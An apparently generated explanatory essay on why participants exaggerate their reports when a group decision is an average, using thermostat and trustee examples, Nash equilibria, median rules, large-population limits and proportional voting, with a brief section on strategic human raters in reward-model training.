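# Why people exaggerate when a group decision is an average, even in very large groups

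## Averages, medians and truthful reports

Under the average rule, a group chooses a quantity by having each participant name a number and taking the arithmetic mean. Economists study the rule as part of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The rule is simple and every participant's number affects the result, but participants can often gain by asking for more than they want.

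Five colleagues share an office with a thermostat that runs from 10 to 30 °C. Each morning everyone writes down a temperature, and they set the thermostat to the average. Anna wants 20 degrees, Ben 21, Carla 24, and David and Ella 25 each. If all five write down what they want, the requests add up to 115 and the room settles at 23.

Carla finds 23 a little cool. Suppose she writes 29 instead of 24 while the others stay honest. The requests now add up to 120, so the average is 24, exactly the temperature she wanted. Her request makes up one fifth of the average, so raising it by five degrees warms the room by one. David wants 25, but he would have to ask for 35 to get it, and the dial stops at 30. Asking for 30 still gets him 24 instead of 23. Ben, who finds 23 too warm, can write 11 and get the 21 he wants.

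### The thermostat as a game

A participant's *ideal point*, written b, is the outcome they like best. Carla's is 24 degrees. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, use an office air conditioner as their example. They assume that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has one best outcome and, of two outcomes on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. So Carla prefers 23 degrees to 22, and 25 to 27. The definition doesn't determine whether she prefers 22 or 26, which are on opposite sides of her ideal point, so someone who minds cold much more than heat can still have single-peaked preferences.

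A *report*, written s, is the number a participant submits, true or not. Its *weight*, w, is the share of the average that it makes up, which is 1/5 for each of the colleagues and 1/n when n participants count equally. The outcome y is then

y = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, with weights that add up to 1.

An average can give voters different weights. French firms pay a training tax and choose which schools or programmes receive their money. Renault and Trannoy (2011) point out in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* that this amounts to a weighted average vote. With two possible recipients, a firm's report is the fraction of its tax that it sends to one of them, and its weight is its share of all the tax paid.

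An *exaggeration* is a report that lies on the same side of the others' average as the participant's ideal point, but further from that average. Carla's request of 29 is an exaggeration because the other four participants' honest requests average 22.75, her ideal point is above that, and 29 is higher still.

A participant's *best response* is the report that serves them best, given what the others report. In the *averaging game*, each person picks a report and the average rule sets the outcome, so a participant's best response is the number that would bring the average to their ideal point, or the nearest number the dial allows. Against four honest colleagues, Carla's best response is 29. If Anna and Ben drop to 10 while David and Ella go up to 30, she would need to report 40, but the dial stops at 30, so her best response is 30.

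A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of reports in which nobody can do better by changing their own report alone. The last column of this table shows an equilibrium. Five honest requests are not an equilibrium here, because every colleague would want to change theirs.

| Colleague | Ideal point | Best response to four honest colleagues | Room temperature that results | Report in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
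| Anna | 20 | 10 | 21 | 10 |
| Ben | 21 | 11 | 21 | 10 |
| Carla | 24 | 29 | 24 | 30 |
| David | 25 | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Ella | 25 | 30 | 24 | 30 |

The equilibrium reports average 22 degrees. Anna and Ben would like the room cooler but are already reporting the lowest temperature allowed, and the other three would like it warmer but are already reporting the highest. Carla, David and Ella are worse off than if all five had been honest, but each would do even worse by being honest alone. If Carla went back to writing 24, for example, the room would fall to 20.8. Anna and Ben are better off because they had more room to exaggerate. Anna can ask for ten degrees less than she wants, while David can ask for only five more. Renault and Trannoy call the gap between the outcome of strategic reports and the average of the true ideal points, here one degree, the *strategic bias*.

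A rule is *strategy-proof* if no one can gain by reporting untruthfully, whatever their preferences and whatever the others report. Carla's 29 is enough to show that the average rule is not strategy-proof. If every colleague's ideal point were either 10 or 30, nobody could exaggerate and the honest average would stand, but strategy-proofness has to hold for every group.

### What changes under the median

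Suppose the thermostat is instead set to the median, the middle request when all five are sorted. Honest requests of 20, 21, 24, 25 and 25 give 24 degrees. Ben wants the room cooler, but if he writes 10, the sorted requests become 10, 20, 24, 25 and 25, and the median is still 24. He can move the median only by writing a number above 24, which would make the room even warmer. David wants the room warmer, but he can move the median only by writing a number below 24, which would make it cooler. Carla wants 24 degrees, so she has no reason to misreport.

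This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If someone's ideal point is below the median that results when they report honestly, a lower report leaves the median unchanged, and a higher one either leaves it unchanged or pushes it up, away from what they want. The same reasoning applies in reverse to someone whose ideal point is above the median, and a person whose ideal point is the median has nothing to gain. The argument holds even if others report dishonestly, so reporting one's ideal point is what Louis and colleagues call *weakly dominant* under the median, meaning that no other report ever does better, whatever the rest of the group does.

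Under the average, each extra degree Carla writes on her slip raises the room temperature by a fifth of a degree, until she reaches the end of the dial. Under the median, moving a request further out on its side of the middle doesn't change the temperature.

The assumption of single-peaked preferences matters here. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if people may rank three or more possible outcomes in any order, a rule for choosing among them is strategy-proof only if one person dictates the result. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that when preferences are single-peaked, the median and closely related rules are strategy-proof without a dictator.

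Under a strategy-proof rule such as the median, no one can gain by misreporting, but odd equilibria are still possible. If all five colleagues write 12, none of them can shift the median alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, even though they all dislike that temperature. Louis and colleagues prove that any outcome can arise this way. They treat the result as largely a theoretical artifact, since it would take remarkable coordination for everyone to settle on the same unwanted number.

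The median also has a drawback, which Renault and Trannoy use to defend the average. If Carla comes to prefer 22 degrees instead of 24, and Anna 22 instead of 20, the changes cancel out and the honest average stays at 23, but the median falls from 24 to 22. If the original preferences stay the same and two newcomers join, one who wants 10 degrees and one who wants 30, the median stays at 24 while the average falls to about 22.1. A group could reasonably want either kind of balance, but Renault and Trannoy prove that no rule can have both if it also gives a unanimous group what it wants. A group that cares how far apart its members are, and not just who is on which side, has a reason to average, even though averaging gives members an incentive to exaggerate.

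### Galton's cranks

The statistician Francis Galton made this complaint about averages before game theory existed, in a 1907 letter to *Nature* titled *One Vote, One Value*. According to his biographer Karl Pearson, in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he was thinking of juries assessing damages and councils fixing sums of money, where each member ought to have equal authority. Averaging their estimates defeats that aim because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", as Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*. Galton preferred the median because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too low or too high. The office example illustrates this, since three of the five colleagues would vote to turn the heating up from the honest average of 23 degrees.

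Galton was writing about people who sincerely hold outlandish views, not people who exaggerate strategically. Whether or not the person means it, moving one request by ten degrees changes the office's average by two degrees, and moving it by one degree changes the average by a fifth of a degree. Louis and colleagues quote his remark when discussing workers who exaggerate on purpose, and it fits them well, because a sensible person who submits a crank's number has as much influence on the average as a crank does.

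### Raters and reward models

AI developers make a related kind of group decision when they train models on human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual procedure. A *rater* reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score, so that the differences between scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. They then train a language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. The reward model estimates something the raters share when they agree, but it still gives each answer only one score when they disagree, and Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting it then becomes a way of aggregating preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For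 Economics* (2026) likens the result to a hidden social welfare function, a formula for trading off different people's interests. In the mathematical model in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), anonymous pooled feedback affects the trained system only through the share of labels that favour each answer, which is an average of zeros and ones. The group can be very large. For an update in April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. Raters who care how the finished model behaves may therefore have a motive to misreport, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing training methods are not strategy-proof.

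### The claim and its premises

The claim under study is that when a decision is the average of what people report, nearly everyone does best by reporting an extreme value, however large the group and however small their weight in it. To extend the thermostat example, imagine an office building with 500 workers, a hundred with the same tastes as each of the five colleagues. One worker who wants 24 degrees and asks for 30 warms the building by 0.012 degrees. Nobody could feel that change, but it is in the direction she wants, so she has no reason to hold back if exaggerating has no downside for her. The argument needs five premises.

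1. A report always moves the outcome. Under an exact average it does. On a thermostat that rounds to whole degrees, a push of 0.012 would nearly always do nothing and once in a while would tip the temperature by a full degree.

2. Exaggerating is free. Renault and Trannoy assume outright that voting involves no costs. In a real office there may be a *lying cost*, such as discomfort at writing down something untrue or the risk that a colleague sees the slip. It would not have to be large to outweigh 0.012 degrees.

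3. Reports have a lowest and a highest permitted value. Without an end to the dial, each person could always find some number that brings the average to their own ideal point. Two people with different ideal points would then go on outbidding each other, and no equilibrium would exist.

4. Participants care about the outcome. A colleague who works from home has little reason to bother with the thermostat, and a paid rater who will never use the finished model may have just as little reason to slant a label.

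5. Participants know which way to push. Carla can ask for more heat because she knows that the room will otherwise be too cool for her. In Renault and Trannoy's version of the game everyone knows everyone else's preferences and weights. A rater looking at two answers on a screen may have no idea what the other raters chose.

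## Why the best report to an average is an extreme one

Carla's best request was 29 degrees, although she wanted 24, because her request made up only a fifth of the average and she had to use it to bring the whole average to 24. The same reasoning applies to anyone in an averaging game, and is easiest to write down on a scale from 0 to 1, where 10 °C becomes 0, 30 °C becomes 1 and Carla's ideal point of 24 °C becomes 0.7.

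### The best-response formula

Multiply each of the other participants' reports by its weight, add up the results and call the total S. Someone with weight w who reports s then gets the outcome

y = S + ws.

They want y to equal their ideal point b. Solving for s gives the report that would achieve this:

s = (b − S)/w.

If that number lies between 0 and 1, it is the best response, and the participant gets exactly what they want. Otherwise, the best response is the nearer end of the scale, as Renault and Trannoy (2003) point out in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*. If the number is below 0, the outcome is above b even when the participant reports 0, and any higher report would move it further away. If the number is above 1, the outcome is below b even when the participant reports 1, and any lower report would reduce it further. This requires only single-peaked preferences,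 so it doesn't matter how quickly a person's satisfaction drops as the outcome moves away from their ideal point.

In Carla's case, the other four requests become 0.5, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75, and a fifth of their sum is 0.51. The formula gives (0.7 − 0.51)/0.2 = 0.95, which is 29 degrees on the original dial.

A participant can place the outcome anywhere from S to S + w, a range as wide as their weight. A shareholder with 60% of the votes can get any outcome between 0.4 and 0.6 whatever the others report, and may have to report something moderate to get it. One of a hundred equal participants has a range only 0.01 wide, so their best report is 0 or 1 unless their ideal point falls inside that range.

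The formula can also be written with the others' average, a, in place of S. Since the others' weights add up to 1 − w, S equals (1 − w)a, and the report that would bring the outcome to b is

s = a + (b − a)/w.

The participant starts from the others' average and moves towards their own ideal point, going 1/w times the distance between the two. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, call 1/w the exaggeration factor and note that people with less influence exaggerate more. The table shows this for someone who wants 0.6 when the others average 0.5.

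| Number of equal participants | Report that would bring the average to 0.6 | Best report on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 1 |

### One rater in a million

Suppose that a million raters score an AI model's answer from 0 to 1 and the developers take the average. One rater wants the final score to be 0.6, and the other raters' reports contribute S = 0.5. Her weight is 0.000001, so to get her way she would have to report

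(0.6 − 0.5)/0.000001 = 100,000.

The highest report allowed is 1, so she reports 1, which makes the average 0.500001. Reporting her true preference of 0.6 would have made it 0.5000006, so exaggerating moved the average 0.0000004 closer to what she wants.

The formula implies that even someone with so little influence has reason to exaggerate, because she has almost no risk of overshooting. Carla has to stop at 29 degrees because asking for 30 would make the room slightly too warm for her. The rater could overshoot only if S were already within a millionth of 0.6. Otherwise, her best report is 0 or 1. Her gain is minute, so even a small penalty for exaggerating could outweigh it, but there is none.

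### Who reports what in equilibrium

The argument so far holds the other participants' reports fixed, but those participants have the same incentive to exaggerate. Renault and Trannoy prove that the averaging game always has a Nash equilibrium, and that if there are several, they all produce the same average.

In equilibrium, everyone whose ideal point is above the outcome reports 1 and everyone whose ideal point is below it reports 0. Anyone who wanted a higher outcome but reported less than 1 could bring the outcome closer to their ideal point by raising their report a little. Only a person whose ideal point is exactly the outcome can report something in between. When all the ideal points differ, there is at most one such person, whom Li and colleagues call the "lucky winner".

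There cannot be two equilibrium outcomes, say 0.4 and 0.5. Anyone who reports more than 0 when the outcome is 0.5 must have an ideal point of at least 0.5. When the outcome is 0.4, that person wants a higher one, so they report 1. Everyone else reports 0 when the outcome is 0.5, so they cannot report less when it is 0.4. Since nobody reports less in the 0.4 equilibrium, its average cannot be lower.

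If people share an ideal point, more than one set of reports can be an equilibrium. *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes* (Yamamura, 2008) gives the example of three voters who all want the midpoint of the scale. Any three reports that average to the midpoint are an equilibrium, including 0, 0.5 and 1.

### Five trustees

Five trustees of a medical charity must decide what share of its budget goes to research, with the rest going to patient care. Each names a share, and they adopt the average. The shares they want are 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.9. If they all report these honestly, research gets 0.48 of the budget, but in equilibrium it gets 0.40.

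| Trustee | Ideal point b | Others' contribution S | (b − S)/0.2 | Equilibrium report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Grace | 0.35 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Hugo | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Iris | 0.45 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Jonas | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1 |

As the table shows, nobody can do better by changing their own report. Hugo has exactly what he wants, and the other four are already reporting the end of the scale that suits them.

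As in the office, some people have more room to exaggerate than others. Jonas can add only 0.1 to his honest report, while Iris adds 0.55. Frank, Grace and Hugo together take off 1.05. The total therefore changes by −0.4, which shifts the average of the five reports by −0.08. This shift is the strategic bias.

### The equilibrium outcome is a median

With equal weights there is a quick way to find the outcome without working through anyone's best response. Renault and Trannoy show that it is the median of the n ideal points together with n − 1 fixed values, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. For the trustees the fixed values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Sorted with the ideal points, they make

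0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, **0.4**, 0.45, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9,

and the fifth of these nine numbers is 0.4.

Each fixed value is the average that results when a certain number of people report 1 and the rest report 0. If k people want more than the equilibrium outcome and the other n − k want less, the outcome is k/n. The sorted list has k ideal points and n − 1 − k fixed values above k/n, and n − k ideal points and k − 1 fixed values below it. Both groups contain n − 1 numbers, so k/n is in the middle. A similar count works when the outcome is somebody's ideal point.

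For the office thermostat, with a dial from 10 to 30 °C, the formula's four fixed values are 14, 18, 22 and 26 degrees. The median of these and the five colleagues' ideal points is 22, which matches the earlier answer. If the dial ran from 0 to 40 °C, the fixed values would be 8, 16, 24 and 32, and the equilibrium temperature would rise to 24, although nobody's tastes had changed. Whoever chooses the limits of the scale therefore has some control over the decision.

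For unequal weights, Renault and Trannoy replace the fixed values with running totals of the weights, starting from the person with the highest ideal point. Suppose four people want 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the median of these three totals and the four ideal points is 0.4. The two people who want more than 0.4 report 1, which contributes 0.3 to the average. The person who wants 0.4 has a weight of 0.3, so they report one third to add the remaining 0.1. With equal weights, the average would be 0.5, and all four people would report 0 or 1.

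Exaggeration also undermines Renault and Trannoy's defence of the rule, which was that an average reflects how far apart people are. In equilibrium, the average mostly reflects how many people are on each side. If Jonas came to want 0.5 instead of 0.9, the honest average would fall from 0.48 to 0.40, but he would still report 1 and the equilibrium outcome would not change.

### Why forming a coalition doesn't help

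In the averaging game's equilibrium, people cannot do better even by agreeing to change their reports together. A Nash equilibrium in general guarantees only that no one can gain by acting alone. Two countries in an arms race, for example, could both gain by agreeing to disarm. Renault and Trannoy credit the argument about the averaging game to a 1994 paper by Bilodeau on taxpayers who choose which schools receive their money.

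A coalition will agree on a change only if all its members prefer the new outcome. If the new outcome is lower, they must all have ideal points below the present outcome. But everyone with such an ideal point is already reporting 0, so they can't push it lower. Likewise, everyone who wants a higher outcome is already reporting the maximum. Frank and Grace could meet in secret before the trustees' vote, but they would find no joint change that benefits them both. A coalition of people from both sides could move the outcome, but its members would disagree about which way.

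A general pact to be honest fails for the same reason. Iris and Jonas would welcome one, since it would raise research from 0.40 to 0.48 of the budget, but Frank, Grace and Hugo would be worse off. In the office, Anna and Ben would refuse such a pact. Exaggeration therefore doesn't leave everyone worse off, at least as long as people care only about the outcome and cannot pay each other. If people also dislike lying, a pact can benefit everyone. For example, two people who want 0.4 and 0.6 get 0.5 whether they report honestly or report 0 and 1, so both would prefer that they both report honestly.

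### Other kinds of average

Using a different formula may not avoid the problem. Yamamura considers every rule that meets four conditions: any outcome on the scale is possible, it doesn't matter who submits which report, small changes in a report have small effects, and raising any report always raises the outcome. He proves that under all these rules the equilibrium outcome is unique and is again a median of the ideal points and n − 1 fixed values. The first fixed value is the outcome when one person reports the maximum and everyone else the minimum, the next is the outcome when two people report the maximum, and so on.

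Yamamura and Kawasaki later extended this work in a 2013 article. *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, by Nunez and Xefteris, describes their rules as averaging mechanisms, in which the group averages the reports and then applies an increasing function to the result. Suppose the trustees square the average to be cautious about funding research. The fixed values become 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64, and the median of these and the five ideal points is 0.36. Hugo, Iris and Jonas now report 1, and Frank and Grace report 0. The average is 0.6, and its square is 0.36. Squaring has changed the outcome and moved Hugo's report from one end of the scale to the other, but every report is still at one end or the other.

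Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location*, reach a related result from a fairness condition. They require that if k of the n participants share an ideal point, the outcome is no further from it than 1 − k/n. If half of the participants share an ideal point, for example, the outcome must be within 0.5 of it. The average meets this condition when people report honestly. They prove that every continuous rule that meets the condition, and under which a higher report always raises the outcome, has the same equilibrium outcome as the average.

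They also study the median with evenly spaced fixed values as a voting rule in its own right, where the fixed values work like ballots from imaginary "phantom" voters. This rule is strategy-proof. The trustees could add four phantom ballots at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, report honestly, and take the median to arrive at the same 0.40.

Yamamura considers it good news that self-interested voters reach an outcome that a reasonable strategy-proof rule would also have chosen. The bad news, in his view, is that no rule that meets his conditions can produce the average of people's true ideal points in equilibrium, since changing the formula only moves the fixed values. This result depends on the condition that a higher report always raises the outcome. That condition excludes the ordinary median, and it also excludes trimmed means, where changing a dropped report has no effect.

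### What participants need to know

To use the best-response formula, a trustee needs to know only one fact about the others, S. Someone with a very small weight needs only a rough idea of S, since all that matters is whether it is above or below their ideal point. So although the equilibrium table seems to assume that every trustee knows what the others will report, the argument doesn't depend on that strong assumption.

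Even so, the right direction to exaggerate in is not always obvious. Iris wants 0.45. If the other four trustees were honest, S would be 0.39 and her best report would be 0.3, because reporting 0.45 would make the average slightly too high for her. In equilibrium her best report is 1, because Frank, Grace and Hugo all report 0. She has to anticipate how much the others will exaggerate as well as what they want. Jonas's direction is much clearer, and a person whose ideal point is exactly 0 or 1 reports it honestly whatever the others do.

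The trustees can find the right direction by trial and error, without learning anyone else's ideal point. Suppose they start with honest reports and then revise them one at a time in alphabetical order, each seeing only the current total. After one round, Frank and Grace are at 0, Hugo has gone up to 0.65, Iris to 0.7 and Jonas to 1, and the average is 0.47. Over the next three rounds, Hugo comes down to 0.3, 0.05 and finally 0, while Iris climbs to 0.95 and then 1. The average falls to 0.45, then 0.41, and then the equilibrium value of 0.40.

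Li and colleagues explain why this process settles down. They assume that people want to minimise the squared distance between the outcome and their ideal point, and they define a single quantity for the whole group:

φ = y² − 2(w₁b₁s₁ + w₂b₂s₂ + … + wₙbₙsₙ).

When one person changes their report, φ changes by exactly as much as their squared distance does. So φ falls whenever someone reduces their own squared distance, even if that leaves others worse off. The equilibria are exactly the sets of reports that minimize φ, and people who take turns choosing their best responses move towards them.

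Taking turns matters, however. If all five trustees revise at once, each responding to the previous round, the average goes from 0.48 to 0.26, then to 0.67, 0.20 and 0.85. After that it alternates between 0.20 and 0.85 forever. In every round most of them overcorrect together, because each responds as if the others' reports will stay the same.

Many groups get only one round, and nobody sees the other reports beforehand, so people have to act on what they expect. With squared distances, Li and colleagues find that the best-response formula still holds if S is replaced by its expected value. They consider the case in which ideal points are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everybody knows only this about the others. Each person then reports 0 if their ideal point is at or below (1 − w)/2, and 1 if it is at or above (1 + w)/2. In a group of five, the cut-offs are 0.4 and 0.6. In a group of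 a million, only people within half a millionth of 0.5 report anything in between. On average, one person falls between the cut-offs, whatever the size of the group.

Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population*, had already shown that this pattern doesn't depend on evenly spread tastes or squared distances. Participants in their model know the weights and how likely different tastes are among the others, but not anyone's actual taste. Each participant reports 0 if their taste is below a lower cut-off and 1 if it is above an upper cut-off. The two cut-offs converge as the largest weight in the group approaches zero. Someone with a large weight may want to fine-tune a risky outcome with a moderate report. Someone with a small weight can only shift the outcome slightly, so they either leave it unchanged by reporting 0 or raise it as much as they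 can by reporting 1.

Mistaken expectations can still lead people to exaggerate in the wrong direction. If the five trustees believe that tastes are evenly spread, Frank, Grace and Hugo report 0, Jonas reports 1, and Iris reports 0.25, because she expects the others to average 0.5. In fact they average 0.25. Research gets only 0.25 of the budget, far less than Iris wanted, partly because of her own low report. Had she known the others' reports, she would have reported 1.

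If a participant expects the others to average exactly b, the gap b − a is zero and the best report is the honest one, b. This case could matter in practice, because people often have no better guide to other people's opinions than their own. Both models with uncertainty exclude it by assuming that one person's taste carries no information about anyone else's. But when weights are small, even a slight gap can make exaggeration the best choice. For the rater who wants 0.6, expecting the other 999,999 to average just 0.000001 less is enough to make 1 her best report.

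Li and colleagues also consider people who want the outcome to be as far as possible in one direction. An extreme report is best for them whatever anyone else does, so they don't need any expectations about the others. For example, a rater may think that an answer deserves 0.7 but want the finished model to write many more like it. If a higher average score always makes that more likely, she should score it 1.

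## What the average becomes in a very large group

Two of the five trustees wanted research to get more than it did in equilibrium, and it got two fifths of the budget. In a small group, the outcome may not match the share of people who want more if someone's ideal point is exactly the outcome, but in a very large group one person's report barely changes the average.

### An equation for the outcome

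Renault and Trannoy turn this observation into an equation. Let F(y) be the share of people whose ideal points are y or lower. Then 1 − F(y) is the share who want more than y, and the outcome solves

y = 1 − F(y).

As y goes from 0 to 1, the left side rises from 0 to 1 and the right side falls from 1 to 0, so there is exactly one solution. Renault and Trannoy prove that if the group's members are drawn at random from a large population with a continuous spread of tastes, the equilibrium outcome converges to this solution as the group grows.

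If F(y) = √y, for example, half the people want 0.25 or less, and only a tenth want more than 0.81. The true mean is the area under the curve 1 − √y between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.333. The strategic outcome solves y = 1 − √y. With t = √y, this becomes t² + t − 1 = 0, so t is about 0.618 and y is about 0.382. About 38% of people want more than 0.382 and report 1, and the other 62% report 0, so the average is about 0.382.

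The strategic bias in this example is 0.049 upward, even though most people are pushing down. The 62% on the low side reduce their reports by only 0.127 on average, because most of them already want something close to 0. The 38% on the high side raise theirs by 0.333 on average.

When people have unequal weights, the equation uses the share of the total weight held by those who want more than y, rather than their share of the group. Renault and Trannoy call this weighted share H(y). Suppose ideal points range evenly from 0 to 1 and each person's weight is proportional to their ideal point. Then H(y) = 1 − y², and the outcome is 0.618, while honest reports would give a weighted average of 0.667. With equal weights, both figures would be 0.5.

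### How large the bias can be

Someone who knows only the true mean can still work out limits on the outcome. Suppose the outcome is y, so that a share y of the group wants more than y and the rest want less. The true mean is lowest if everyone on the high side wants only a shade more than y and everyone on the low side wants 0. It is then y × y, or y². The true mean is highest if everyone on the high side wants 1 and everyone on the low side wants only a shade less than y. It is then y + (1 − y)y, or 2y − y². Writing μ for the true mean and solving for y gives Renault and Trannoy's bounds:

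1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ.

The table compares them with the possible range of the median. Renault and Trannoy use the median as a benchmark because a majority vote would select it.

| True mean | Possible outcomes of the averaging game | Largest possible strategic bias | Possible medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.32 | 0.22 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.21 | 0 to 1 |
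| 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.80 to 1 |

Renault and Trannoy's bounds allow a strategic bias of up to 0.25, slightly more than the maximum of about 0.21 that they state. Their figure is for a true mean of one half, where the range of possible outcomes is widest, but the bias in one direction can be larger when the mean is off-centre. If half the group wants 0 and the other half wants 0.5, the true mean is 0.25. Everyone in the second half reports 1, so the average is 0.5, which is exactly what they want and 0.25 above the true mean.

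This example also shows why people with central ideal points gain the most from exaggerating. A person who wants 0 or 1 has no room to exaggerate, while a person who wants 0.5 can move their report by 0.5 in either direction. Someone who wants 0.1 could add 0.9, but would do so only if the outcome were below 0.1, which requires at least nine tenths of the group to want 0.1 or less. Usually that person wants a lower outcome and can reduce their report by only 0.1. When the true mean is low, the people in the centre of the scale are all above it, so their exaggerations add up. Renault and Trannoy suggest limiting the permitted reports, as Italy, Portugal and Spain do when taxpayers earmark part of their taxes. If reports in the example were capped at 0.5, the outcome would be 0.25, the same as the true mean.

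The shape of the distribution determines the direction of the bias. With equal weights, the outcome is above the true mean if ideal points become steadily rarer from 0 to 1, as in the square-root example, and below it if they become steadily more common.

When the true mean lies between 0.25 and 0.75, the averaging game has a narrower range of possible outcomes than the median. The difference is greatest in a polarized group. If 51% want 0 and 49% want 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.49. But a narrower range doesn't guarantee a better result. In an example from Renault and Trannoy, 60% of the population have ideal points spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and the other 40% want 0.4. The true mean is 0.28, the median is 0.33, and the averaging game gives 0.40.

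### When people don't know each other's preferences

The equation assumes that everyone knows everyone else's ideal point, which is impossible in a group of thousands. But Renault and Trannoy prove that the outcome converges to the same solution in their Bayesian version of the game, where people know only how likely different ideal points are. In the square-root example, people who want more than about 0.382 report 1 whether or not they know anyone else's ideal point.

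In a very large group, people can predict the average almost perfectly without knowing what any particular person wants, because errors in predicting individuals average out. If everyone uses a cut-off of 0.382, the share who report 1 in a random group of 100 will typically differ from 38.2% by about five percentage points. In a group of a million, the typical difference is 0.05 percentage points.

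This result needs stronger assumptions than single-peaked preferences. Renault and Trannoy assume that each further step away from a person's ideal point hurts more than the last, and that people's tastes are independent. Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If nobody knows whether the whole population leans high or low, adding more people doesn't remove the uncertainty. People with tiny weights would still report 0 or 1, but some would regret which one they chose once they saw the outcome.

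### Voting for parties

In *A Spatial Voting Model where Proportional Rule Leads to Two-Party Equilibria* (2001), Francesco De Sinopoli and Giovanna Iannantuoni found the same pattern in elections. In their model, each party has a fixed position between 0 and 1, and government policy is the average of the parties' positions, weighted by vote share. A voter has to choose one of the parties' positions, whereas the trustees could name any number they liked.

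Let L be the position of the leftmost party and R the position of the rightmost. In an electorate of n voters, one person who switches parties moves policy by at most (R − L)/n. A voter whose ideal point is more than (R − L)/n to the left of the current policy does best to vote for the leftmost party, because that vote pulls policy furthest left and can't overshoot the voter's ideal point. The same holds on the right. With a million voters and parties at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, only people within 0.0000007 of the final policy have any reason to vote for the party at 0.5.

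The policy in a large electorate solves

y = L × F(y) + R × (1 − F(y)),

which becomes Renault and Trannoy's equation when the extreme parties are at 0 and 1. If voters' ideal points range evenly from 0 to 1, the three parties above produce a policy of 0.529. About 53% vote for the party at 0.2 and 47% for the party at 0.9. If everyone voted for the nearest party instead, the one at 0.5 would win 35% of the vote.

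An extreme party also has an incentive to become more extreme. If the party at 0.2 moves to 0, its share falls from 53% to 47%, but policy still moves left, from 0.529 to 0.474, because each remaining vote moves the average further left. De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni show that this effect outweighs the lost votes however voters are spread, as long as they are strategic.

In their account, voters respond to where policy would otherwise end up and have no attachment to the parties. One of their examples adds a president, and policy is five sixths the president's position and one sixth parliament's. The parties are at 0, 0.5 and 0.6, and voters' ideal points are again spread evenly. The leftmost party wins 9% of the parliamentary vote if its own candidate is president, 47% if the president is from the middle party and 55% if the president is from the rightmost party. People who voted for the president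 on the right then vote left for parliament to pull policy back.

These predictions contradict a familiar generalization, associated with Maurice Duverger, that proportional representation favours many parties. De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni cite Austria, where two parties shared 80 to 90% of the vote or more between 1945 and 1987, as evidence that proportional systems can have few parties. Austria is better evidence for their prediction about the number of parties than for their prediction that the extreme ones survive. They acknowledge that their policy formula is unrealistic and treat it as a limiting case. In a real parliament, a party outside the governing majority may have almost no influence. When they change the formula to count only the parties in the winning coalition, the votes go to the two most extreme parties in it, provided that no single voter can decide which coalition wins.

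Some economic models represent a large population as infinitely many people, each with a weight of exactly zero. In such a model nobody's vote affects policy, so no one can gain by voting differently, and every possible pattern of voting is an equilibrium. De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni therefore treat a very large electorate as a finite one that keeps growing. Each person's weight shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the reason to exaggerate remains.

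A real voter doesn't know how many others will vote. *Poisson voting games under proportional rule* (De Sinopoli and Meroni, 2021) makes the number of voters random, so that people know only its expected value. With two parties, the model has exactly one equilibrium for any expected number of voters. Everyone to the left of a dividing point votes for the left party, and everyone else votes for the right party. When the expected number is tiny, a voter is probably the only one, so the best choice is the nearer party and the dividing point is close to the midpoint between the two. As the expected number grows, the dividing point converges to the policy in the earlier model. For parties at 0.2 and 0.9 and voters spread evenly, it starts near 0.55 and approaches 0.529. With more than two parties, a small electorate can have several equilibria, but in the limit only the two most extreme parties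 win votes.

### Several projects at once

The results change when a group divides a budget among three or more projects. Each person proposes a complete division, and the group averages the proposals for each project separately. Researchers usually measure a person's dissatisfaction by adding up the gaps between the outcome and that person's ideal division. Someone who wants to spend 30, 10 and 60 euros on three projects and gets 20, 20 and 60 is 20 euros away from their ideal.

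*Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025) treats each of n people as controlling 1/n of the money. It proves that a set of proposals is an equilibrium exactly when nobody gives money to a project that ends up with more than they want it to have. Anyone who did so could get an outcome they prefer by moving that money to a project that has less than they want.

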